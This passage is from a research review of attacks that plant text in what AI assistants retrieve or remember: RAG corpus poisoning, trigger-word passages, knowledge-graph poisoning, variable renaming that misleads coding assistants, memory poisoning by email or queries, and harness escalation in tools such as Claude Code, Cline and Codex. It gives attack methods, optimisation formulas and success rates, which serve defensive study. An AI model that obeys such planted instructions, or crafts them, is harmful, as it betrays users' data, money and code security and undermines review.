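| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When the model receives one planted passage and four genuine ones, the attack still succeeds about half the time. The genuine passages may not contain the answer, so this doesn't necessarily mean that models prefer a false passage to a true one. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly. Retrieving more passages reduces the attack's success rate, but slowly. With 50 passages in the context, at most five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

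Checking whether passages are relevant offers limited protection. The attack succeeded 74–78% of the time against CRAG, a system that scores the quality of retrieved passages before the model uses them. Reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages by relevance, would probably have the same weakness, because the planted passage is about the question.

The attack succeeded less often against an agent that ran its own searches over several steps, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets. Such an agent writes its own queries, which match the copied question less closely, and it can gather more evidence before answering. Rewording the user's question before the search had a smaller effect, and the attack still succeeded 79–93% of the time.

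These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at weighing conflicting passages. But retrieval doesn't depend on the answering model, so a better model alone won't keep planted passages out of the context.

Later attacks need less planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *DenialRAG* (2026) also work with a single document. In practice, one edit to a shared page attracts less attention than five new pages that all answer the same question.

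### A trigger word instead of a whole question

PoisonedRAG's attacker has to guess entire questions. In the attack that Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, designed, the attacker only has to guess a word. They choose a trigger, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity, and plant one document that the retriever should pick whenever a question contains the trigger and ignore otherwise. To build it, they search for a string of tokens that minimises

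$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(E_p, E_{q_j}\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(E_p, E_{q_j\oplus t}\big)\Big]$$

where $E_p$ is the vector of the planted passage, $q_j$ an ordinary question and $q_j \oplus t$ the same question with the trigger $t$ added. Lowering $L$ moves the passage away from ordinary questions and towards those with the trigger. The search is necessary, because a passage that merely repeated the trigger many times never reached the top five.

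The rest of the passage is a command, sometimes preceded by a second optimised string that makes the model less likely to refuse. The basic attack assumes the attacker has the parameters of both the retriever and the answering model, which is realistic only for systems built from public models.

The tests used more than eight million MS MARCO passages, 25 questions per trigger and four small open models. The planted document ranked in the top five for at least 89% of questions. When the command was to express hatred of the trigger, the models did so for 80–96% of questions, and never did so without the attack. When the command was to refuse to answer, they refused 67–100% of questions, but they often refused without the attack too. Gemma-7B refused 57% of questions about Spotify with no attack and 67% with one, so the attack added only about ten percentage points. More harmful commands worked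 less often. Llama 3 8B produced a death threat for 28% of questions. It also made an email call that the user hadn't asked for in 64% of cases.

Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about files on the user's own computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they optimised the planted document against a public one. It still ranked first for a question about Xbox, and the assistant gave the hostile opinion. In a second test, the assistant printed the emails it had retrieved. These demonstrations used chosen cases and give no success rate, but they show that the method can work on a product whose retriever the attacker has never examined.

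### Retrieval from knowledge graphs

Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph instead of comparing a question with raw passages. In Microsoft's GraphRAG framework, a language model first extracts entities and their relations from the whole collection, then groups related entities and summarizes each group. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant entities, relations, summaries and text together. This suits questions that take several steps, such as how to mitigate a piece of malware when one document identifies the technique it uses and another describes how to stop that technique.

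Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that GraphRAG's design makes PoisonedRAG less effective. The extracting model may drop the planted statement, or favour the genuine account when given both. GraphRAG also prioritises relations whose entities have many connections, and an entity that appears only in planted text has few.

The GragPoison attack targets a relation that several questions share. For example, if many users ask how to detect or mitigate the Stuxnet worm, the attacker plants a claim that Stuxnet now uses a different technique. The claim includes a recent date and a reason for the change, so it seems to update the genuine documents rather than contradict them. Other planted sentences connect the false technique to other entities, which raises its rank. Each planted text affected two to three questions on average.

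They tested about 300 questions in each of four subjects. Success here means any wrong answer:

| Subject | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

GragPoison's success rates were almost the same, at 74–95%, when only the attacker's chosen answer counted as a success, rather than any wrong answer, so the system's own mistakes can't explain much of the result. Leaving out the date lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points on average, probably because a model can't check a claim about events after its training against what it already knows. *KEPo* (2026) similarly forges a history of how a fact changed.

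An attacker who can edit existing documents may need to change very little. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that altering less than 0.05% of a collection cut the accuracy of a graph-based system's answers from 95% to 50%.

The most effective countermeasure Liang and colleagues tried was labelling every paragraph with a trustworthiness score. They gave suspect sources 3 out of 5 and clean ones 5 out of 5, which reduced GragPoison's success on the general-knowledge questions from 89.2% to 45.7%. This suggests that provenance records could help, but the researchers knew which paragraphs they had planted. An operator would have to work out the scores without that knowledge, and text planted through a trusted employee's hijacked account would score 5 out of 5.

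### Harmless code that misleads a coding assistant

A software project is also a document collection that coding assistants search. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, examined seven major assistants and found that all of them gathered code from the project without being asked. None let the programmer see, limit or log what it gathered.

In this attack, a contributor with permission to change a project's code renames variables without altering what the program does. The planted text contains no command or false statement, and a reviewer would see a harmless tidying-up. When another programmer later asks for new code, the renamed variables are in the context, and the model's suggestion may leave out a safety check. In a demonstration on GitHub Copilot, shortening one variable's name led the assistant to suggest a database query open to SQL injection instead of the safe one it had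 suggested before. GitHub appears to have fixed this case after the researchers reported it.

Finding a name that works takes many attempts. The researchers automated the search using the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output. If $\alpha(C)$ is the confidence given code $C$, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ are two renamings that each lower it, then applying both usually lowers it at least as far as the better of the two:

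$$\alpha(g_i \cdot g_j(C)) \le \min\big(\alpha(g_i(C)),\, \alpha(g_j(C))\big)$$

The search therefore tries single renamings first and then combines the most promising ones until the model makes a mistake. For models that don't reveal these probabilities, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it tries renamings at random.

In the tests, eight models received a Python problem and three solved problems from the same set, with instructions to follow the naming style of the examples. Among the problems a model had solved correctly, the search found a renaming that caused an ordinary bug in an average of 84% of cases. It found one that left the code working but introduced a security flaw in an average of 52% of cases, with 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4.1. Each security flaw took roughly 3,000 to 6,000 queries to produce.

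These figures reflect what a patient attacker can find if they can reproduce the victim's context, so they are much higher than the chance that any given renaming causes harm. In real use, the attacker must also predict what the victim will ask for and which files the assistant will gather. Štorek and colleagues argue that this is feasible because companies tend to standardise on a few assistants, whose prompts an outsider can extract. They acknowledge, however, that a renaming may not work in a different context.

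### From chosen questions to a deployed system

PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate applies only when the attacker has planted five passages about a question and a user asks that question in the expected words. Suppose the company assistant in the earlier example answers 20,000 questions a month, ten of them about the payroll server, and the attack succeeds on half of those ten. Five answers a month would be wrong, or 0.025% of the total, but each could let a stranger into the payroll system.

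The low overall share also makes the attack hard to notice. Zou and colleagues tested planted passages, built without access to the retriever, on 1,000 questions the attack did not target. The retriever returned planted passages for 0.3% of these questions, and none of the answers changed. A company that tested its assistant on a random sample of questions would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

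Other researchers have tried to design attacks that work without knowing the user's question in advance. *MIRAGE* (2025) presents one that also requires no access to the system's internals. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a similar attack on a collection of only 60 policy rules, using planted rules that rank highly for every type of query. Small collections like this are common inside companies, and a planted passage competes with fewer other passages in them than in Wikipedia.

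It is harder to draw conclusions about the open web from these experiments, because most use a fixed collection of documents and a retriever that ranks by similarity. On the web, an attacker has to get past a search engine that also uses other signals, and several attackers may be promoting different answers to the same question. According to recent benchmarks cited in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), success rates measured with a single attacker can mislead in that situation. Research has begun to address the open web. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures how readily search agents endorse manipulated web content, and *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) studies evolving attacks on such agents.

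Every attack in this section depends on someone being able to add or change a document, so the most direct remedy is to restrict who can do that. This would stop an outsider from editing the payroll page, but not an employee with a grudge. It also helps less where documents are added automatically. *DenialRAG* lists company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as possible entry points, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Some assistants also write to their own stores. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) used a malicious add-on to get social media comments into an agent's memory. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend access control, integrity checks and provenance records, but point out that each of these also keeps out some useful documents.

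## Laboratory experiments on long-term memory

An attacker can plant text in an assistant's long-term memory without permission to edit it, because the assistant writes the memory itself. The assistant only has to encounter the text during ordinary work and treat it as worth saving. In later sessions, the harness may return the text to the context alongside true memories, usually without any record of its source. In most experiments, getting text saved is fairly easy. How often the saved text changes later behaviour varies much more, and it can happen far less often when the assistant also has genuine memories.

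### Four routes into memory

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways an agent comes to save something to memory, each of which an attacker can use.

- *Explicit instruction.* The agent saves something because a message tells it to. An attacker can hide such a request in a web page or an email, often worded as the user's own preference. One version tells the agent to save the text only once the user says "yes" or "ok", which the user will probably do soon for some other reason.
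- *Standing policy.* The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. The attacker writes something that fits this description, such as a network guide stating that staff normally re-enter their passwords on a certain website. A made-up log of a successful task also works, and gives the agent a false precedent to copy.
- *Compaction.* The agent summarises its history into memory when the context fills up or the session ends. An attacker can repeat a claim in several wordings so that it seems important. Making the document long enough also sets off the summary while the claim is still in the context.
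- *Turning experience into a procedure.* Some agents convert a finished task into reusable steps. If the instructions for that task included a download from the attacker's server, the procedure will include it too. The agent then treats every run without an error as confirmation, and builds later revisions around the bad step.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure these attacks. They ran it on two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the model. After each session, they used another model to check whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. They then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the reply reflected the planted text.

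On average, 50.46% of attempts put the text in memory, and 41.05% of those later affected a reply. Each figure is the midpoint between two very different agents:

| Attack | Route | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effective | HERMES: written | HERMES: later effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
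| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible fact | Standing policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Standing policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Poisoned procedure | Experience | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The product of the two rates, averaged across attacks, is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the harness. HERMES saves to memory more freely and begins compaction at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The features that help HERMES retain useful information also make it easier to poison.

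These results may not hold for other models. For email, Slack and web tasks, the benchmark also put the planted text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside data, rather than delivering it through a tool call as would happen in real use.

Detectors built for prompt injection missed much of the planted text, especially when it looked like ordinary information, because a false network policy can read exactly like a true one. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tried, caught 84.44% of the overt attacks but only 42.50% of the fact-like ones. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks increased its detection of fact-like text from 18% to 47%, but it then caught slightly fewer overt attacks and raised more false alarms.

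### Poisoning a memory that users share

Some assistants keep a single memory for all their users, so that everyone benefits from past work. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can poison such a memory just by asking questions, in an attack called MINJA.

The assistants they studied save each question together with the reasoning that answered it. When a new question arrives, the harness retrieves the most similar old ones as examples for the model to imitate. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The ideal record would pair a normal question about A with reasoning about B. But the attacker can't write the reasoning, because the assistant does that, and it has no reason to mention B. MINJA gets round this in three steps:

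1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds an *indication prompt*, a few sentences claiming that A's data has moved to B's record.
2. The assistant starts its reasoning with a *bridging step*, a statement that A's data is now under B, and goes on to look up B. The memory saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with the last part of the indication prompt removed. The harness retrieves the earlier record as an example, so the assistant supplies the missing link itself. The attacker repeats this until only the normal question remains, a process the researchers call *progressive shortening*.

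In symbols, let $a_v$ be the normal question about the victim $v$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the parts of the indication prompt. Let $b_{v,t}$ be the bridging step from $v$ to the target $t$, and $R_{a_t}$ the reasoning that would answer the same question about $t$. The saved record changes as follows:

$$\big([a_v, r_1, \dots, r_n],\; [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}]\big) \;\to\; \big([a_v, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}],\; [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}]\big) \;\to\; \cdots \;\to\; \big(a_v,\; [b_{v,t}, R_{a_t}]\big)$$

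The question in the final record looks harmless and closely resembles what a doctor would ask about patient A, so the harness is likely to retrieve that record.

Dong and colleagues tested a health-record agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, mostly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each pair of victim and target, the attacker sent 10 or 15 attack queries, mixed in with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Other papers often quote an earlier version's figures for the two rates, over 95% and over 70%.

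The attack depends on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the account of a user with a separate memory, but hijacking an account is a much harder first step than asking questions.

### What genuine memories do to the attack

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested MINJA again on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

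This is probably because genuine records were retrieved instead of planted ones. This agent retrieved the three records with the smallest edit distance from the new question, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. A genuine question about the patient needs fewer changes than an attack question with extra sentences attached. Raising the number of attack prompts from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving ten records instead of three did, raising success to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

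However, the experiment was small, covering one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a hospital stay, with 50 different indication prompts. The test with genuine memories was probably smaller still, because a rate of 6.67% would fit one success in 15 but can't come from 50 attempts. The attack was also weaker than the original, with two attack prompts where Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries. In the published example, even the shortened prompt contained the instruction to switch patients, so the planted records never reached the clean final form that makes MINJA's records easy to retrieve.

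Dong and colleagues had themselves varied the number of harmless queries, with mixed results. On MIMIC-III, increasing them from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. On eICU, another intensive-care database, where the attack swapped medications rather than patients, the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%. For the shopping agent, it stayed near 98%. The researchers suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and differ little from one patient to the next, so the planted records compete with many similar harmless ones.

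Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. That may be too optimistic, because a genuine record only helps if it ranks above the planted one, and records about other patients might do little to protect a newly admitted patient.

The researchers also tried to keep planted text out by giving each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1 and storing only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidates scored 0.4 or less, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 82 of 151 candidates scored 1.0 and were stored, and 54 of those were poisoned. No threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones, because they all had the same score.

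### Poisoning a private memory by email

Many personal assistants take questions only from their user but process emails from strangers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents GhostWriter, an attack designed for such assistants. In the main example, an email mentions that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

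The attacker wants the harness to retrieve the false memory when the user makes a particular kind of request, but can't see the memory or its retriever. GhostWriter therefore uses a public collection of emails as a stand-in. The attacker groups these by topic, finds the topic $T$ closest to the intended request, and rewrites the planted text $p$ until its average similarity to that topic is high enough:

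$$\mathrm{Score}(p, T, E) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q_i \in T} \cos\big(E(p), E(q_i)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the attacker's encoder, $q_i$ are the emails in the topic, and $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the tests, the assistant used a different encoder.

Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each memory already held a simulated work week of emails and meetings. The assistants stored about 98% of the planted texts. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the harness retrieved them about 94% of the time when the user made the matching request. The activation rate, measured after retrieval, averaged about 60% across all the models. It was lowest with ExpeL, at 28–63%. ExpeL stores past attempts at tasks, which the model seems to treat as examples rather than facts.

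A standard prompt injection from the AgentDojo benchmark got into memory about as often, but affected later requests at most 16.7% of the time. It was designed to hijack the current task, so it rarely matched what the user asked for later.

GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, flagged 85% of the planted texts containing commands but only 6% of those containing false statements or polite requests. However, polite wording seldom got assistants to exceed their permissions, for example by sending an email without the user's review.

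### Following planted text through later tasks

Yang and colleagues used MemoryDojo to measure how much of a user's later work a planted memory affects, since a single matching request shows only that the memory can work. MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 sessions involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker adds text to one tool reply, normally in the first session, and then does nothing more. The attacker's aims are simple, such as sending $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

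The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. One of these, A-MEM, saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. The planted text came back in 89.84% of later tasks, and the assistant did what the attacker wanted in 23.39% of those:

$$0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.21$$

So the attack affected about 21% of all later tasks. The retrieval rate here already takes account of the write rate, which was 98.92%. The other systems gave quite different results, even though four of the five stored nearly everything:

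| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks in which it returned | Share of those in which it took effect | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
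| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Much of the variation comes from how each system stores and returns text. Graphiti keeps a full copy of each session but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the planted text was still in the store word for word, but none of the returned facts contained it. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, which sometimes drops the planted text altogether.

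A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, produced the optimised text by revising the wording over several rounds. It had a description of the memory system and tested each version on practice tasks separate from the benchmark. With Letta, the planted text returned only slightly more often than before, but when it did, it took effect 64% of the time, up from 24%. The new wording mainly made the assistant more likely to comply.

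Optimised text also spread more. In sessions where A-MEM retrieved the planted text, it wrote new entries containing that text about 40% of the time before optimisation and 63% after. Several consistent memories may make the instruction look like established practice.

The same wording worked on other models with varying success. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned the planted text in 38% of later tasks, but the assistant acted on it in fewer than 1% of them. Memora with the same model was affected in 49% of later tasks, more than with GPT-5.6-Luna.

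The attack was less effective when the memory already held more material. When the researchers planted optimised text halfway through a trajectory instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected with A-MEM fell from 44% to 32%. They also filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations before the first task. The attack then affected 5.32% of later tasks with Memora, 4.66% with A-MEM, 2.58% with Mem0, 1.54% with Graphiti and none with Letta. These trajectories mixed all four kinds of work, which also makes attacks less successful, so the conversations don't fully explain A-MEM's drop from 21%. The comparison is cleaner for Letta, because the attack had affected around 15% of its later tasks in mixed trajectories without the conversations.

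The harmless conversations were ordinary chats unrelated to the tasks, for instance about documentaries. They still reduced how often planted text was retrieved, so genuine memories can have this effect even when they concern a different subject. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. With Memora, the attack affected about one task in 19 but worked at least once in 45% of runs.

### When no single memory looks harmful

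A filter that checks each memory before storing it works only if harmful memories look harmful on their own. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of attack that exploit this limitation. The first plants one false record, such as a wrong address for a company's server. The second splits the falsehood into pieces that arrive separately, such as that the company has two servers, that the newer one is faster, and that the newer one has a certain address. The third plants a record, such as an instruction to copy the month-end report to an outside address, that has no effect until a certain task comes up.

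The experiment covered 1,227 cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without defences, the planted memories changed the reply to the one the attacker wanted in 62.55% of cases. The rate was 45% for single records, 52% for split ones and 77% for dormant ones. Dormant records probably succeeded most often because the test always included the task that triggers them. Checking records for consistency when they were written to memory cut the rate to about 5% for single records, but only to 23% for split records and 28% for dormant ones. Researchers at the University of Calgary have also studied delayed effects, using 2,614 trajectories.

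To confirm that the planted records caused the wrong replies, Gao and colleagues removed them from the retrieved memories and ran the task again. Between 89% and 96% of the poisoned replies became correct. They used the same method to measure how pieces of a split attack work together. Let $r$ be the reply with all memories present, $r_{-i}$ the reply without memory $i$, and $d$ the difference between two replies. Then

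$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

where $r_{-ij}$ is the reply without either memory. Suppose an attack needs both pieces, and that a fully changed reply counts as 1. Removing either piece stops the attack, so $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are both 1. Removing both also gives 1, which makes $\Omega_{ij}$ equal to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. For two unrelated memories it would be about zero. The average for split attacks was 0.176, so the pieces did depend on each other, though less strictly than in this ideal case.

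*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines five points at which an attacker could interfere as an agent forms memories. The attacker might change the saved text or add fake experiences for the agent to learn from. The other three methods can mislead the agent using only genuine experiences: making a lesson seem to apply more widely than it does, choosing which experiences the agent keeps, and changing the order in which it processes them. For instance, an agent that remembers only the times when skipping a check did no harm will learn to skip it.

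Pan and colleagues tested six models on 1,016 scenarios. Averaged over the five methods, success ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on multiple-choice questions, and from 49% to 87% for the same models when they answered freely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly 29% of the time when it learned from the attacker's selection of experiences, compared with 96% when it learned from all of them. When the experiences were identical and only their order changed, it behaved correctly 78% of the time after a random order and 42% after the attacker's order. The size of the effect of order depends on how the agent updates its memory, and especially on what it processes last. Pan and colleagues imposed these conditions directly, so their rates don't measure how easily an outsider could create them.

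Seo and colleagues demonstrate one way an outsider can control what an agent saves to memory. The attack has two parts that each look harmless. The attacker posts biased comments under popular social media threads, written as ordinary opinions with no instructions to an agent. The attacker also publishes an add-on for OpenClaw that summarises such threads and saves selected comments to memory. The add-on detects the attacker's comments by a statistical pattern in their wording that readers won't notice, and labels each saved comment so that the agent retrieves it when the user asks about the topic.

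The add-on passed all eight malware scanners the researchers tried and the official checks at ClawHub, a marketplace for such add-ons. In tests with 7,000 comments, at least 96% of replies from six smaller models were biased in the attacker's favor. GPT-5.5 reached 91% on two of the four kinds of task and showed some bias on the other two. But the user has to install the add-on first, and otherwise the comments would have to get into memory without its help.

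### Why the headline rates differ

Attack success rates in these studies run from about 5% to 98%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Figure | What counts as success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | 98% | The planted text is in memory | All attempts |
| Dash and colleagues | 50% | The planted text is in memory | All attempts |
| Dash and colleagues | 41% | A later reply reflects it | Attempts that reached memory |
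| Dong and colleagues | 77% | The reply contains the attacker's reasoning | Questions about the victim, after 10 or 15 attack queries |
| Gao and colleagues | 63% | The reply matches the attacker's answer | Tasks designed to bring out the planted text |
| Yang and colleagues, A-MEM | 21% | The assistant does what the attacker wanted | All later tasks |
| Yang and colleagues, A-MEM | 46% | The same, at least once | Runs |
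| Pan and colleagues | 35–87% | The reply switches to the attacker's answer | Questions answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory |

How often a system stores planted text is the wrong measure of harm. Graphiti stored planted text in 98% of MemoryDojo runs, but the attack affected only 8% of later tasks. GhostWriter's 60% rate also does not mean that most of a user's work is at risk, because the researchers chose requests that fit the planted text. MemoryDojo's 8% is a share of all later tasks, including many for which the planted text is irrelevant.

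The number of attempts matters as well. OpenClaw stored plausible false facts only 8.3% of the time, which sounds reassuring. But an attacker can send more than one email. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a

$$1 - (1 - 0.083)^{10} \approx 0.58$$

or 58% chance of at least one getting in. Real attempts would be less independent than that, since an assistant that ignores one version of a claim may ignore the next for the same reason. On the other hand, all these experiments put the planted text in front of the assistant by design. A real email might end up in a spam folder, and a real web page might never come up in a search.

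## Security analyses of deployed assistants and cloud services

Security researchers study deployed assistants in two main ways. Some read the code of a harness, or probe the functions a provider offers to outside developers, and list every route by which planted text could reach the model. Others attack a finished product and publish the result. A successful attack proves that one version of the product was vulnerable, but it provides little evidence of how often the attack would succeed, because researchers seldom report how many attempts failed.

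### How a harness can promote planted text

Li and colleagues, who examined twelve harnesses, write each source of context as a triple:

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ the message role, and $\sigma_k$ the scope, from a single session up to everything the user does. Context privilege escalation happens when text from a source the attacker controls, $S_j$, turns up in the same or similar words in a source with a higher role or a wider scope:

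$$s_k \simeq s_j \quad \text{and} \quad (\rho_k > \rho_j \ \text{ or } \ \sigma_k > \sigma_j)$$

An attack demonstrated on Claude Code gives the attacker's text a higher role in the model's context. A user asks the agent to build a website like one she has seen, and the agent downloads that site's source files. When it opens one of them, Claude Code automatically searches the surrounding folders for skills, which are short files of instructions for a particular job, and finds one that the attacker put there. The skill's description enters the context as a user message, whereas the text of a web page would have entered as a tool reply. The model chooses the skill because the description fits the task. A skill can also contain commands that Claude Code runs while loading it, so the attacker's code runs on the user's computer. No warning appears, because the user has already approved the program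 that the command uses.

Their example of a rise in scope uses Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A cautious user checks the obvious instruction files, then runs Gemini CLI in a sandbox meant to prevent changes outside the project's folder. But the attacker's file is several folders deeper, among what look like automatically generated files, and Gemini CLI loads it at launch. The file contains a prompt for the model to save an instruction to the user's global memory. The tool for saving memories can write outside the sandbox, so the instruction affects every later project, even if the user deletes the original one.

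A harness can also carry out an attack that the model has detected. In another demonstration, a software maintainer asked the coding agent Cline to check a bug report and to print any suspicious instructions instead of following them. The model printed the instructions, but Cline identifies tool calls by searching the model's output for certain tags, and the printed text contained those tags. The harness therefore wrote two files for the attacker. One contained instructions for future sessions to approve the attacker's contributions without review, and the other let Cline run commands without asking for permission.

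The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from a test of Codex, which some projects use to review proposed code automatically. A contributor submitted code with a serious security flaw and a file that takes precedence over the project's own instructions to Codex. The file excluded the folder containing the flaw from the review, and Codex approved the code. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Codex reported the flaw.

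### Counting the routes

Li and colleagues sort such methods into 16 attack vectors. Seven exploit the variety of sources that harnesses load, and two exploit the tags that mark where each piece of context begins and ends. The other seven exploit the rules for choosing, replacing and reloading sources.

To find out how common the openings are, they built a tool that uses a language model to read a harness's code and list its sources of context. The tool then puts a random string in each source, runs the harness, and checks whether the string appears in the request to the model. It listed 463 sources and confirmed 282, between 15 and 41 per harness. Most of the rest were fixed text or had no room for an instruction. Of the confirmed sources, 183 entered the context as system messages and only 30 as tool replies.

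The researchers describe all 282 as vulnerable, but this test shows only that text in those places reaches the model. An attacker still has to get it there. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of sources in which the second had a higher role or a wider scope than the first, and found 1,761. For each pair, they put an instruction in the first source telling the agent to copy some text into the second. They then deleted the instruction, started a new session with an unrelated request, and checked whether the copied text loaded and whether the model followed it.

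| Harness and model | Pairs | Copied text loaded | Model followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 127 | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 78% | 78% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 71% | 61% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 80% | 64% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 468 | 48% | 47% |
| All twelve harnesses, GPT-5.5 | 1,761 | 75% | 59% |

These percentages are shares of possible routes, so they don't measure how likely a real attack is to succeed. Some routes start in a configuration file on the user's own computer, which an outsider would first have to reach. The copied text also asked for something harmless, such as a greeting in the reply, and a model might refuse a more damaging request. However, the researchers used one simple template throughout and expect that a skilled attacker could make more routes work.

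The researchers reported their findings to the makers of all twelve harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the risk. The researchers also want each vendor to publish a list of everything its harness loads, with the role and scope of each item. Harnesses currently assign different roles even to similar files. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file as a user message, while Cline, OpenClaw and several others load it as a system message.

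### Apps that share a ChatGPT conversation

OpenAI gives every ChatGPT app a function for adding messages to the conversation, so an attacker who publishes an app doesn't need to find a gap in the harness. The function has good uses, such as letting a recipe app ask the model to suggest substitutes for an ingredient. Wang and colleagues found 888 apps in OpenAI's catalogue in May 2026, up from 122 in December 2025, and 75 of them used the function. The malicious app in their demonstration, described earlier, used it to get ChatGPT to search for hotels in Osaka instead of Tokyo.

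They read the code that ChatGPT sends to the user's browser and discovered that this function accepts settings that OpenAI doesn't document. One gives an app's message the system role, so that it outranks what the user says. Another hides the message from the chat window. Together, these settings let an outside developer give the model high-priority instructions that the user can't see. The researchers suspect that the settings exist for OpenAI's own apps, and they found no outside app using them.

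Researchers tested two kinds of planted text. The first takes effect when the user asks for something, such as a hotel, and changes the request that the model sends to another app. The second is an instruction to use the other app immediately, without any request from the user. The first kind is harder to notice because the user gets a wrong answer from an app they chose to use and will probably blame that app.

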